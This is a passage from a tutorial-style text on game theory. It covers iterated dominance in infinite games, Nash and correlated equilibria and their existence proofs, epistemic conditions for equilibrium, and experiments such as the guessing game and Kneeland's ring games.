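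Order can also matter for strict dominance in infinite games. In another of Battigalli's examples, two players each choose a number from the list 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, or choose 1. A player who chooses a number below 1 gets that number. A player who chooses 1 gets 1 if the other does too, and otherwise gets nothing. Each number below 1 is strictly worse than the next one up, so if the players delete every dominated number at once, both are left with 1. But if they first delete every number below 1 except 1/2, elimination stops there, with 1/2 and 1 left for each player. The numbers that dominated 1/2 are gone, and 1 doesn't dominate it because a player who chooses 1 gets nothing if the opponent chooses 1/2. The proof for finite games relied on every belief having a best response. Here, a player who expects the opponent to choose 1/2 has none, because there is always a higher number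 below 1.

Chen, Long and Luo (2007), in *Iterated Strict Dominance in General Games*, restore order independence by comparing each strategy with all those in the original game, including deleted ones. Their procedure also eliminates 1/2, because the deleted strategy 2/3 is better. In some infinite games, however, it leaves a smaller game with Nash equilibria that aren't equilibria of the original.

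None of these complications arises if each player's strategy set is closed and bounded and payoffs change continuously with the players' choices. Battigalli notes that the order of elimination then doesn't matter and that elimination again leaves exactly the rationalizable strategies. Competition between sellers often violates the continuity condition, because a seller who undercuts a rival slightly may win all the customers. But if prices must be in whole cents and can't exceed some maximum, the game is finite, so the results for finite games apply.

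## What is a Nash equilibrium, and how does it relate to iterated elimination?

In iterated elimination, we judge each strategy by whether some belief could justify it. Nash equilibrium is a stricter standard. It is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to what the other players actually do. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) allowed these strategies to be mixed and assumed that players act independently, without communicating or forming coalitions.

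If $p_i$ is player $i$'s mixed strategy and $p_{-i}$ stands for the others' strategies, the combination $p$ is a Nash equilibrium when

$$u_i(p_i, p_{-i}) \;\ge\; u_i(s_i, p_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every pure strategy } s_i.$$

We only need to check deviations to pure strategies, because a mixed strategy's payoff is an average of the payoffs of its pure strategies. For the same reason, the pure strategies a player uses in an equilibrium must all earn the same payoff. If one earned less than another, the player would gain by shifting probability from it to the other.

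Agents that learn from a limited number of rounds can rarely meet this condition exactly. A looser condition, the ε-Nash equilibrium, requires only that no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. In matching pennies, suppose Column shows Heads half the time and Row shows Heads 55% of the time. Row can't gain by switching, since Heads and Tails both earn 0 on average. Column also earns 0 on average, but would earn 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 by always showing Tails, so this is a 0.1-Nash equilibrium.

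### Finding a mixed equilibrium

In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but Row prefers football and Column prefers ballet. Apt (2011), in *A Primer on Strategic Games*, uses these payoffs:

| | Column chooses football | Column chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses football | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row chooses ballet | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both choosing football is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing ballet. To find an equilibrium in which they randomize, let Column choose football with probability $q$. Row then expects $2q$ from football and $1 - q$ from ballet. Row will randomize only if these are equal, which requires $q = 1/3$. If Row chooses football with probability $r$, Column expects $r$ from football and $2(1 - r)$ from ballet, and these are equal when $r = 2/3$. In this equilibrium, they end up in the same place with probability 4/9, and each has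 an expected payoff of 2/3.

Each player's equilibrium probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs. If Row's payoff from meeting at the football rose from 2 to 3, Column's probability of choosing football would fall to 1/4, and Row's would stay at 2/3. At equilibrium, every mixture earns a player the same, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff has no reason to keep to these exact probabilities.

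### Why every finite game has an equilibrium

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. His 1951 proof uses an adjustment rule. Start from any combination $p$. For each pure strategy $s$ of player $i$, let $g_i(s)$ be what the player would gain by switching to $s$, or zero if the switch would bring no gain. The rule adds these gains to the probabilities and rescales:

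$$p_i'(s) = \frac{p_i(s) + g_i(s)}{1 + \sum_{s'} g_i(s')}.$$

For example, if both players of matching pennies are certain to show Heads, Row wins and cannot gain by switching. Column gets −1 and would get 1 by playing Tails, a gain of 2, so the rule raises Column's probability of Tails from 0 to 2/3.

The rule leaves a combination unchanged exactly when the combination is an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, all the gains are zero, so the rule changes nothing. Conversely, suppose the rule leaves $p$ unchanged. Each player's payoff is an average over the strategies they use, so at least one of those strategies earns no more than the average and has a gain of zero. The rule divides that strategy's probability by 1 plus the player's total gain. The probability can stay the same only if the total gain is zero, so the player can't do better by switching.

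All that remains is to show that the rule leaves some combination unchanged. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which applies to any continuous rule that maps a closed, bounded and convex set of points into itself. Each condition excludes a way for every point to move:

- **Bounded:** adding 1 moves every number on an endless line.
- **Closed:** halving moves every number between 0 and 1 if the set leaves out 0 itself.
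- **Convex:** a quarter turn moves every point of a ring.
- **Continuous:** a rule with a jump could send every number up to 1/2 to 1, and every number above 1/2 to 0.

In a finite game, the set of mixed strategies is closed and bounded, and expected payoffs change continuously with the probabilities. The set is also convex, because an average of two mixed strategies is another mixed strategy. Matching pennies has only four combinations of pure strategies, and in each the loser would rather switch.

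Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, had already given a shorter proof that works directly with best responses. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to best responses because they can jump. In matching pennies, Row's best response changes from Tails to Heads as Column's probability of Heads passes one half. At exactly one half, every mixture of the two is a best response, which fills the gap. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem allows for such cases, but it requires the set of best responses to be convex, which it is because a mixture of two best responses is also a best response. It also requires that if the others' strategies converge, and a sequence of best responses to them converges too, the limit of the best responses is a best response to the limit of the others' strategies. This holds because payoffs are continuous.

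Infinite games may have no Nash equilibrium. In Apt's version of price competition, two firms can each charge any price above zero and up to 100. The cheaper firm gets all the customers, and firms with equal prices share them. Whatever the prices, a firm that isn't the cheaper one can gain by undercutting its rival. *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) uses a broader notion of equilibrium than Nash's, and obtains equilibria for infinite games by approximating them with finite ones and taking limits.

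### Two links with iterated elimination

Iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies never removes a strategy that a player uses in a Nash equilibrium. Suppose it did, and consider the first round that removes such a strategy. Call the strategy $s$ and its owner player $i$. Some mixture $m$ strictly dominates $s$ in the game at the start of that round. That game still contains every strategy the other players use in the equilibrium, so $m$ earns player $i$ more than $s$ does against anything they might play in it. Then $s$ isn't a best response, so player $i$ can't use it in the equilibrium.

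The second link is that if a finite game is dominance-solvable, meaning that elimination leaves a single combination of strategies, that combination is the only Nash equilibrium. The game has at least one equilibrium by Nash's theorem, and any equilibrium must be the surviving combination because, by the first link, it uses only surviving strategies.

Apt illustrates this with a location game from the economist Harold Hotelling. Two vendors each choose one of 11 spots along a street. Each spot has one customer, who goes to the nearest vendor, and the vendors split any customer equally close to both. Spot 2 always attracts at least half a customer more than spot 1, and spot 10 is likewise better than spot 11, so both vendors delete the two ends. Spots 2 and 10 are now the ends, so the vendors delete them for the same reason. After five rounds, only the middle spot is left, so both vendors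 choosing it is the only equilibrium. We can find this without searching through 121 pure combinations and infinitely many mixed ones.

Even when several strategies survive, elimination in a finite game doesn't create new equilibria. Suppose $p$ is an equilibrium of the reduced game, and let $s_i$ be player $i$'s best response to $p_{-i}$ in the original game. As we saw with rationalizability, a deleted strategy can't be a best response to surviving ones, so $s_i$ is still in the reduced game. Since $p_i$ does at least as well as $s_i$ there, $p$ is also an equilibrium of the original game. The two games therefore have exactly the same equilibria.

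Pauly notes that we can therefore use elimination to shrink a game before looking for its equilibria. Nash did something similar in 1951 with a simplified three-player poker game. He used dominance and proofs by contradiction to rule out most of the possible behavior, then solved for the four unknown probabilities that remained. Crescenzi (2025), in *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, makes independence from strictly dominated strategies one of four axioms that only Nash equilibrium satisfies.

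Players in an approximate equilibrium can use dominated strategies, but only with small probability. If a mixture beats a strategy by at least Δ whatever the other players do, using that strategy with probability $q$ instead of the mixture lowers the player's expected payoff by at least $q\Delta$. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, $q$ is therefore at most ε/Δ. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2022) extends this to strategies that become dominated only in later rounds. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and ε is below $\Delta^2/(24N^2A)$, for $N$ players with at most $A$ strategies each, a player's eliminated strategies have total probability at most $2L\varepsilon/\Delta$, where $L$ is the number of rounds. With two players, three strategies each, three rounds, a Δ of 0.1 and an ε of 0.00003, the bound is 0.0018.

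### Equilibria that elimination can't find

A game can have a single equilibrium without being dominance-solvable. As we saw earlier, elimination removes nothing in matching pennies, yet the only equilibrium is for both players to show Heads half the time. If Column showed Heads more than half the time, Row's only best response would be to show Heads every time, and Column would then do better to switch to Tails. Similar arguments rule out Column showing Heads less than half the time, and Row showing it more or less than half the time.

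Matching pennies has no pure-strategy equilibrium, but elimination also usually fails in large games that have one. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (2021) studies games with random payoffs and finds that, even among those with exactly one pure equilibrium, the share that elimination can solve tends to zero as the games grow.

Elimination also removes nothing in the Battle of the Sexes, where each choice is best if the other player makes the same one. That game has three equilibria.

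Eliminating weakly dominated strategies can delete Nash equilibria. Apt adds a third option, Edge, to matching pennies. If either player chooses Edge, both lose 1. Heads is never worse than Edge and sometimes better, so Edge is weakly dominated. If both choose Edge, neither can gain by switching alone, because both would still lose 1. Both choosing Edge is therefore an equilibrium, the only one in pure strategies, and eliminating Edge deletes it. The equilibrium in which each player chooses Heads or Tails with equal probability survives.

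The order of deletion may affect which equilibria disappear. The game we used earlier to show that order matters for weak dominance has four pure equilibria. If we delete T first, we lose the two in which Column plays L, and if we delete B first, we lose the two in which Column plays R. But weak elimination can't delete all the equilibria of a finite game. The reduced game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, and Apt states that every equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original. So every finite game has at least one equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies.

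### What an equilibrium predicts when there are several

In the Battle of the Sexes, Row might choose football, expecting one equilibrium, while Column chooses ballet, expecting the other. Each has played an equilibrium strategy, but the result isn't an equilibrium and both get nothing. Nash called a game solvable if players can combine strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium. Every two-player zero-sum game has this property, and all its equilibria give the same payoffs. In other games, we can list the points where players would have no reason to change what they are doing without knowing which one they will reach.

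Nash gave an example in 1951 where people seemed to favor one equilibrium:

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| b | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

The game has two pure equilibria, a with α and b with β, and a mixed one. Nash remarked that empirical tests showed a tendency towards a and α. A plausible reason is that if the players fail to coordinate, a player who chose a or α loses only 1, while a player who chose b or β loses 4. But whether a pair of strategies is an equilibrium doesn't depend on how much a player would lose by being wrong about the other player.

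Symmetry doesn't solve the problem either. The Battle of the Sexes stays the same if we swap the two players and also swap football and ballet. Only the mixed equilibrium is also unchanged by this swap, so a rule that depends only on payoffs and favors neither player must select it. But the mixed equilibrium gives each player only 2/3, while even the player who does worse in a pure equilibrium gets 1.

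Game theorists have also proposed refinements, which are stricter definitions that exclude some equilibria. The best known is Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection, which keeps an equilibrium only if each strategy remains a best response under at least one pattern of increasingly rare mistakes by the other players. Suppose Row and Column each get 1 if Row plays a and Column plays α, and nothing otherwise. Playing b and β is an equilibrium, since neither player can gain by switching alone, but any chance that Column will play α makes a better than b for Row. Selten's condition excludes this equilibrium, which Nash had already described as unstable. But it excludes neither the football equilibrium nor the ballet one, because a small chance that the other player will make a mistake doesn't make it worthwhile to go to the other place.

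Refinements also give up some of Nash equilibrium's attractive properties. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (Brandl and Brandt, 2023) proves that Nash equilibrium is the only solution concept that gives at least one solution in every finite game and satisfies three axioms. First, a player who has a strategy that strictly dominates all their others must play it with positive probability. Second, if a player has two copies of the same strategy, it must not matter how they divide probability between them. Third, if a combination of strategies is a solution of two games, it must also be a solution when the players choose before a coin toss decides which of the two games is played. Every refinement therefore violates at least one axiom. According to *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025), trembling-hand perfection violates the third.

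Suppose Column gets the same payoff whatever happens. In the first game, Row's strategy a earns 3 more than b if Column plays Left, the same if Column plays Middle, and 1 less if Column plays Right. In the second game, the differences for Left and Right are swapped. In each game, b with Middle is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, because b does better than a if enough of Column's mistakes are Right in the first game or Left in the second. If a fair coin decides between the games, a earns 1 more on average against Left and Right and the same against Middle. Any mistake by Column then favors a, so b can't be part of a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

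A supporter of trembling-hand perfection could reply that the axiom is too strong. Playing b in the first game requires Row to think mistakes towards Right are more common, and playing b in the second requires the opposite, so there is no reason to expect b when the game is uncertain. Under the theorem, anyone who wants a narrower prediction has to give up one of the axioms, but this doesn't show that refinements are mistaken.

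### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

Instead of narrowing the set of equilibria, we can widen it by dropping the assumption that players randomize independently. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination of strategies from a known joint distribution $\pi$ and privately tells each player only their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by replacing a recommended strategy with another:

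$$\sum_{s_{-i}} \pi(s_i, s_{-i}) \left[ u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) - u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \right] \le 0 \quad \text{for all } i,\ s_i,\ s_i'.$$

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which one player's recommendation reveals nothing about the others', but not every correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, a coin toss that sends both people to football or both to ballet is a correlated equilibrium, and each gets 1.5 on average.

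Correlation can also do more than alternate between Nash equilibria. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, discuss this game from the 1974 paper in which Robert Aumann introduced the idea:

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Its three Nash equilibria give each player 4, about 4.67 and about 2.43, respectively. Suppose the mediator instead chooses (Top, Left), (Top, Right) or (Bottom, Left), each with probability 1/3. If Row is told Top, Column is equally likely to have been told Left or Right, so Row expects 4 from Top, 1.5 from Middle and 3.5 from Bottom. If Row is told Bottom, Column must have been told Left, and Bottom earns 7, more than Top or Middle. The same is true for Column by symmetry. Both players therefore do best to follow the recommendations,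 and each gets 5 on average.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is less demanding. Players only have to do at least as well by following all their recommendations as by ignoring them and playing one fixed strategy throughout:

$$\sum_{s} \pi(s) \left[ u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) - u_i(s) \right] \le 0 \quad \text{for all } i,\ s_i'.$$

These two concepts matter for learning because they correspond to two kinds of regret. If $\pi$ is the players' average play, the left-hand side of the second condition is what player $i$ would have gained per round by always playing $s_i'$. Average play is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium if nobody has positive external regret, and a correlated equilibrium if nobody has positive swap regret. The rock-paper-scissors players from earlier, who always make the same move as each other, have zero external regret but positive swap regret, so their play is a coarse correlated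 equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium.

Every strategy played with positive probability in a correlated equilibrium $\pi$ survives iterated elimination. The proof resembles the one for Nash equilibrium. Suppose some of these strategies were eliminated. Let $s$ be one of the first to go, and let $m$ be the mixture that strictly dominates it in that round. When the mediator recommends $s$, the strategies recommended to the other players are all still in the game, so $m$ would earn more than $s$ against any combination of them. At least one pure strategy in $m$ must then earn more on average than $s$, given that recommendation. The player would gain by switching to it, so $\pi$ would not be a correlated equilibrium. A finite dominance-solvable game therefore has only one correlated equilibrium, its Nash equilibrium.

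The proof fails for coarse correlated equilibrium because players can't stop playing $s$ without also giving up all their other recommendations, which may be valuable. Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial introduced the concept in 1978 with a dominance-solvable game in which a coarse correlated equilibrium gives each player 4, while the only Nash equilibrium gives each 3. Approximation is a problem even for correlated equilibrium. Wu and colleagues show that an ε-correlated equilibrium with a tiny ε can still give the only exact equilibrium a probability of zero.

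Surviving elimination doesn't guarantee a place in a correlated equilibrium. Suppose we double the stakes in matching pennies and let the players pass:

| | Heads | Tails | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2, −2 | −2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Tails | −2, 2 | 2, −2 | 0, 1 |
| Pass | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

Elimination removes nothing, because Heads and Tails are still best responses to a player who is sure to show a particular side. But Row will follow a recommendation to show Heads, rather than pass, only if Column is at least three times as likely to show Heads as Tails. With Row's choice written first, this means HH must be at least three times as likely as HT. By the same reasoning, HT must be at least three times as likely as TT, TT at least three times as likely as TH, and TH at least three times as likely as HH. HH must then be at least 81 times as likely as itself, so all four probabilities must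 be zero. Anyone told to show a coin would therefore know that the other player is passing and would rather pass too, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both to pass.

In *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, Brandl (2026) identifies a coin-toss axiom that correlated equilibrium satisfies but the rule allowing every distribution over surviving strategies violates. Suppose strategy a earns 3 more than b against Left and 1 less against Right in one game, and 1 less against Left and 3 more against Right in another. Then b can survive elimination in both games. If a fair coin decides which game is played, however, a earns 1 more than b on average against either Left or Right, so elimination removes b.

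The table shows how the concepts are related in finite games.

| Set | Always contained in | Not always contained in |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibria | Correlated equilibria | |
| Correlated equilibria | Coarse correlated equilibria; distributions over surviving strategies | Nash equilibria (tossing a coin in the Battle of the Sexes) |
| Coarse correlated equilibria | All joint distributions of play | Correlated equilibria (matching moves in rock-paper-scissors); distributions over surviving strategies (Moulin and Vial's game) |
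| Distributions over surviving strategies | All joint distributions of play | Coarse correlated equilibria (both always showing Heads in matching pennies) |

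## What must players know for each concept to predict their play?

We can carry out iterated elimination, or check for a Nash equilibrium, using only the payoff table. To predict that real players will choose accordingly, we also need to know what they believe about the game and each other, which is the subject of epistemic game theory. For iterated elimination, players need beliefs about each other's rationality, with one more level of belief for each round. For Nash equilibrium, they need correct beliefs about what the others will do or expect.

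### One more level of belief for each round

In this literature, a player is rational if their strategy is a best response to their belief about the others' strategies. To believe something means to assign it probability one.

The first game we solved by elimination took three rounds and left only T for Row and L for Column. Each round needs a longer assumption than the one before.

| Round | Deleted | Assumption that justifies it |
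|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | Row is rational |
| 2 | C and R | Column is rational and believes that Row is rational |
| 3 | M | Row is rational and believes that Column is rational and believes that Row is rational |

This extends to all games. A player is first-order rational if they are rational, second-order rational if they are also certain that everyone else is rational, third-order rational if they are also certain that everyone else is second-order rational, and so on. A $k$th-order rational player never chooses a strategy that elimination deletes in the first $k$ rounds.

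The proof is by induction. A first-order rational player chooses a best response to some belief, and a strictly dominated strategy is never a best response, so the choice survives round one. Suppose the claim is true for order $k$, and take a player who is rational to order $k+1$. This player is certain that the others are rational to order $k$, so their belief gives weight only to strategies that survive $k$ rounds. The player is also rational to order $k$, so their own choice survives $k$ rounds. That choice is a best response to a belief about the remaining strategies, so it is not strictly dominated in the game that remains, and it survives round $k+1$.

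Common belief in rationality means that everyone is rational, everyone believes this, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. By induction, players with common belief in rationality choose only strategies that survive iterated elimination of dominated strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) credits this theorem to Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) and Tan and Werlang (1988).

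Conversely, common belief in rationality doesn't rule out any surviving strategy. In a finite game, every surviving strategy is a best response to some belief about the other players' surviving strategies. So for each surviving strategy, we can imagine one kind of player who plays it and holds a belief that makes it a best response. If everyone is certain that the others are all players of these kinds, then everyone is rational, this is common belief, and any combination of surviving strategies can occur.

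These results depend on two further conditions. The first is that players know each other's payoffs. Column can rule out B only by looking at Row's payoffs, so a player who knows only their own payoffs can carry out the first round of elimination but not the second. An uncoupled learning rule, which ignores other players' payoffs, can't reproduce this reasoning and would have to reach the same result through experience.

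The other condition is that players don't think their own choice is evidence about what the others will choose. Suppose Row is convinced that Column will do whatever Row does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Row then expects a payoff of 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so Row can reasonably cooperate even though defecting strictly dominates cooperating.

### Why common belief in rationality doesn't give an equilibrium

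We can see this by adapting a game that the encyclopedia uses to illustrate the theorem:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Y | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | 1, 0 |
| Z | 0, 5 | 0, 0 | 5, 0 |

L strictly dominates R, and once R is eliminated, X and Y both dominate Z. This leaves Row with X and Y, and Column with L and C. Suppose Row plays X, expecting L, while Column plays C, expecting Y. Row can expect L because Row thinks Column expects X, and Column can expect Y because Column thinks Row expects C. Both can be rational and have common belief in rationality, but each is wrong about the other's choice, so each gets 1 and would have got 4 by switching alone.

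Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, observe that if every player is rational and knows what the others will do, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, because each strategy is a best response to the others. The players don't need to know that the others are rational.

They give an example in which two players, Row and Column, each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Both choose B, and each is certain that the other will. But Row thinks there is an even chance that Column is choosing B by mistake, while believing that Row is equally likely to choose A or B, which would make A the better choice. Row's best response is still B, because Column chooses B either way. Both choosing B is therefore an equilibrium even though Row isn't certain that Column is rational. This shows that common belief in rationality isn't necessary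 for equilibrium, and it isn't sufficient either.

Assuming that players know each other's choices is demanding when everyone moves at once. Aumann and Brandenburger's main theorems assume instead that players know each other's conjectures, which are their beliefs about what the others will choose. If each of two players knows the payoffs, the other's conjecture, and that the other is rational, then the two conjectures, read as mixed strategies, form a Nash equilibrium. Here again, to know something means to give it probability one. The result requires only mutual knowledge, meaning that each player knows these things but need not know that the other knows them.

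To see why, take any strategy $a$ that Column thinks Row might play. Column knows Row's payoffs and Row's conjecture about Column, and knows that Row is rational, so $a$ must be a best response to that conjecture. The same argument applies with the players swapped. Each player's conjecture is therefore a mixture of best responses to the other's conjecture, so the two conjectures form a mixed equilibrium.

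On this reading, the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium describe each player's uncertainty about the other's choice, so the players need not randomize. Their actual choices may not form an equilibrium. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, if the players' conjectures match the mixed equilibrium we found earlier, both players are indifferent between their options. Row may then go to the football and Column to the ballet, and both get nothing.

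### Three or more players

With three players, two of them may have different conjectures about the third, so it is unclear which conjecture should count as the third player's mixed strategy. Even if they agree, the players' conjectures may not form an equilibrium. In an example from Aumann and Brandenburger, Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while Matt chooses between West and East. West pays Matt 3 if the coins match and 0 otherwise, and East always pays 2. In the only equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each show Heads half the time, so West is worth 1.5 to Matt and he chooses East.

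Now suppose Matt thinks that each coin is equally likely to show Heads or Tails, but that the two will match with probability 3/4. West then gives him an expected payoff of 2.25, so he chooses it. Rowena and Colin expect this, and each thinks the other's coin is fair. Everyone is rational, everyone's conjectures are common knowledge, and any two players agree about what the third will do. They agree that Rowena and Colin each play Heads with probability 1/2 and that Matt plays West, but these strategies are not an equilibrium.

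The theorem for three or more players therefore needs two stronger assumptions. The players must have a common prior, meaning their probabilities differ only because they have received different information. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge, though mutual knowledge of payoffs and rationality is still enough. Rowena knows her own choice, and because her conjecture about the others is common knowledge, it must be the same whichever side she shows. Under the common prior, the others' choices are then independent of hers. The same reasoning applies to every player, so Matt can't think that the coins tend to match. Further examples show that no finite number of levels of knowledge about the conjectures can replace common knowledge.

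### Where correct beliefs could come from

Aumann and Brandenburger concede that knowing what others will do is a strong assumption, and that knowing what others think may seem even stranger. They suggest that people could know what others think in an established market, though they don't want to make too much of their example. A car buyer may know that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and may know what those statistics are. The buyer then knows the salesman's conjecture about how the buyer will bargain, though the salesman may not know this.

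A convention can also give players correct beliefs about each other's play. Drivers in a country where everyone keeps to the right correctly expect others to do the same, without thinking about anyone's rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions history, culture and evolution as similar sources, especially in games where players want to coordinate. These all give players a record of how people have behaved in the past. In a new game with strangers, players have no such record, and the definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't explain how they would come to agree. Bernheim and Pearce proposed rationalizability for this reason, since it doesn't assume correct beliefs.

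### The puzzle about weak dominance

So far, we have deleted only strictly dominated strategies. Weak dominance has its own version of Pearce's lemma: a strategy is weakly dominated exactly when it isn't a best response to any belief that gives every combination of the opponents' strategies a positive probability. So players who rule nothing out will avoid weakly dominated strategies. But for the next round of elimination, they have to rule out the strategies that they have just deleted. The encyclopedia illustrates the conflict with a game that Larry Samuelson published in 1992:

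| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| D | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

U weakly dominates D, because the two earn the same against L and U earns more against R. If Column is certain that Row won't play D, Column should play L. But if Row is certain that Column will play L, U and D both earn 1, so Row has no reason to avoid D. Column then has no reason to be certain that Row won't play D.

Samuelson proved that this game has no consistent model of the players' knowledge in which they have common knowledge that nobody plays a strategy that weak elimination deletes, but know nothing more. Knowing nothing more means that when two strategies are equally good for one player, the other can't know which one they will choose.

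Adam Brandenburger, Amanda Friedenberg and Jerome Keisler proposed a solution in 2008, in which players hold a ranked list of hypotheses. Column's first hypothesis is that Row plays U. The second, that Row plays D, is infinitely less likely but not impossible, and Column uses it only to choose between strategies that are equally good under the first. The three replace belief with a notion they call assumption. Column assumes that Row is rational if Column considers every possibility in which Row is rational infinitely more likely than any in which Row isn't. As Halpern and Pass (2008) summarize the result in *Iterated Regret Minimization*, weak elimination corresponds to common assumption of rationality, where a rational player avoids weakly dominated strategies.

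This makes weak elimination consistent, but it doesn't answer Hillas and Kohlberg's objection that players have no reason to consider some deleted strategies infinitely more likely than others. Strict elimination needs no such ranking, because a strictly dominated strategy stays dominated whatever else the player rules out.

### The guessing game

In the best-known experiment on these assumptions, each player in a group names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a target of two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The target can't be more than 66.7, so any higher guess is weakly dominated (not strictly, because all losing guesses pay the same). If nobody guesses above 66.7, the target can't be more than 44.4, and after $k$ rounds of elimination the highest remaining guess is $100 \times (2/3)^k$. It takes 12 rounds to get below 1, and in the limit only 0 is left. Everyone guessing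 0 is also the only Nash equilibrium.

Rosemarie Nagel, in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), had groups of students play the game for four rounds and announced the results after each. The average first guess was a little over 36, which survives two rounds of elimination but not three, and nobody began with 0. Guesses fell towards 0 in later rounds. When the Danish newspaper *Politiken* ran the game as a competition in 2005, with a prize of 5,000 kroner, 19,196 people entered and guessed about 33 on average.

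The usual explanation is level-k reasoning. A level-0 player picks a number at random, so the average level-0 guess is 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects level 1 and guesses 22.2. Many *Politiken* readers chose 33.3, and a smaller group chose 22.2. In experiments, most people are between levels 0 and 3.

A player's level differs from their order of rationality. The level-1 guess of 33.3 survives two rounds of elimination, although it takes only one step of reasoning. In the level-k model, changing the assumed level-0 guess would also change every other level's guess, whereas orders of rationality need no assumption about what an irrational player does.

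Defenders of the theory reply that people who guess 33 aren't necessarily irrational. If the average is 36, the target is 24, and a guess of 0 will probably lose. People who expect others to stop after one or two steps should go only slightly further themselves. On this view, the experiment refutes common belief in rationality, but the players may still be rational.

A two-person version makes this reply harder to accept. With two players, the lower guess is always closer to two-thirds of the average, so 0 can never lose. Brit Grosskopf and Nagel found that most people still don't choose 0 the first time they play. Guessing 20 is rational for someone certain that the other player will guess higher, but a player who had noticed that the lower number always wins would have no reason to take the risk. Most of the people who didn't choose 0 probably hadn't noticed that the lower number wins.

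Guesses could have fallen over time without people learning to reason more deeply. If everyone expects the last average to recur and guesses two-thirds of it, an average of 36 leads to guesses of 24, 16 and about 11 in the next three rounds. Players who never take more than one step of reasoning can therefore follow the same path as iterated elimination, as long as they see each round's average.

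### Measuring orders of rationality

A single choice can't show how far someone has reasoned, because they might have picked a surviving strategy by luck. *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) therefore compares each person's choices in two nearly identical games. Each game has four players in a ring, with three actions each. Each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's, with player 1 following player 4. Player 4 has an action that strictly dominates the other two. So player 4 needs only to be rational to choose as elimination predicts, while player 3 needs second-order rationality, player 2 third-order, and player 1 fourth-order.

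The second game differs from the first only in player 4's payoffs, which make a different action dominant. This changes the action elimination predicts in every position. But someone who is only first-order rational doesn't think about other people's payoffs, so in positions 1, 2 and 3 they should choose the same action in both games. Someone who is second-order rational should switch in positions 3 and 4, but not in 1 and 2. Each person played both games in all four positions, spent at least 90 seconds on each, and learned nothing about the others' choices until the end. Kneeland paid them for one of their eight choices, picked at random.

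The individual choices in Kneeland's supplement to the paper give the following counts.

| Highest order | Positions in which the person should switch | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No consistent pattern | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 27 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 31 |
| 3 | 2, 3 and 4 | 25 |
| 4 | All | 26 |

Of the 109 people with an order of at least 1, 79 matched the pattern for their order exactly, and the other 30 departed from it in one of eight choices. Kneeland reports that 93 percent of people were rational, 71 percent were at least second-order rational, 44 percent at least third-order and 22 percent fourth-order. So almost everyone avoided dominated actions, but predictions that depended on four rounds of elimination fitted only about a fifth of people.

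These figures may depend on the game. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020) warn in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* that a game's structure can distort the order of rationality an experiment measures. They found a correlation of only 0.10 between people's orders in ring games and in guessing games. Other experimenters have found more people at low orders when the best response is a row that has a low total payoff and includes a zero, which suggests that some people avoid rows that look bad instead of working out what others will do.

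A low order of reasoning may also reflect a low opinion of others. Someone who could reason through four steps will stop at two if they think everyone else stops at one. To separate this explanation from limited ability, experimenters have told people that their opponents are computers programmed to be fully rational. More people then chose the equilibrium strategy than against human opponents, but many still missed it, so beliefs about opponents explain only part of the gap. Jin (2021) used ring games in which players move in turn and estimated that about half of the people at the second and third orders had reached the limit of their own ability.

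### The Traveler's Dilemma

The Traveler's Dilemma takes far more rounds to solve. An airline has damaged two travelers' identical luggage and asks each to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, the airline pays each traveler that amount. If they differ, both get the lower claim, but the airline adds $p$ for the traveler who made it and subtracts $p$ from the other. When $p$ is 2 and the other traveler claims 100, a claim of 99 earns 101.

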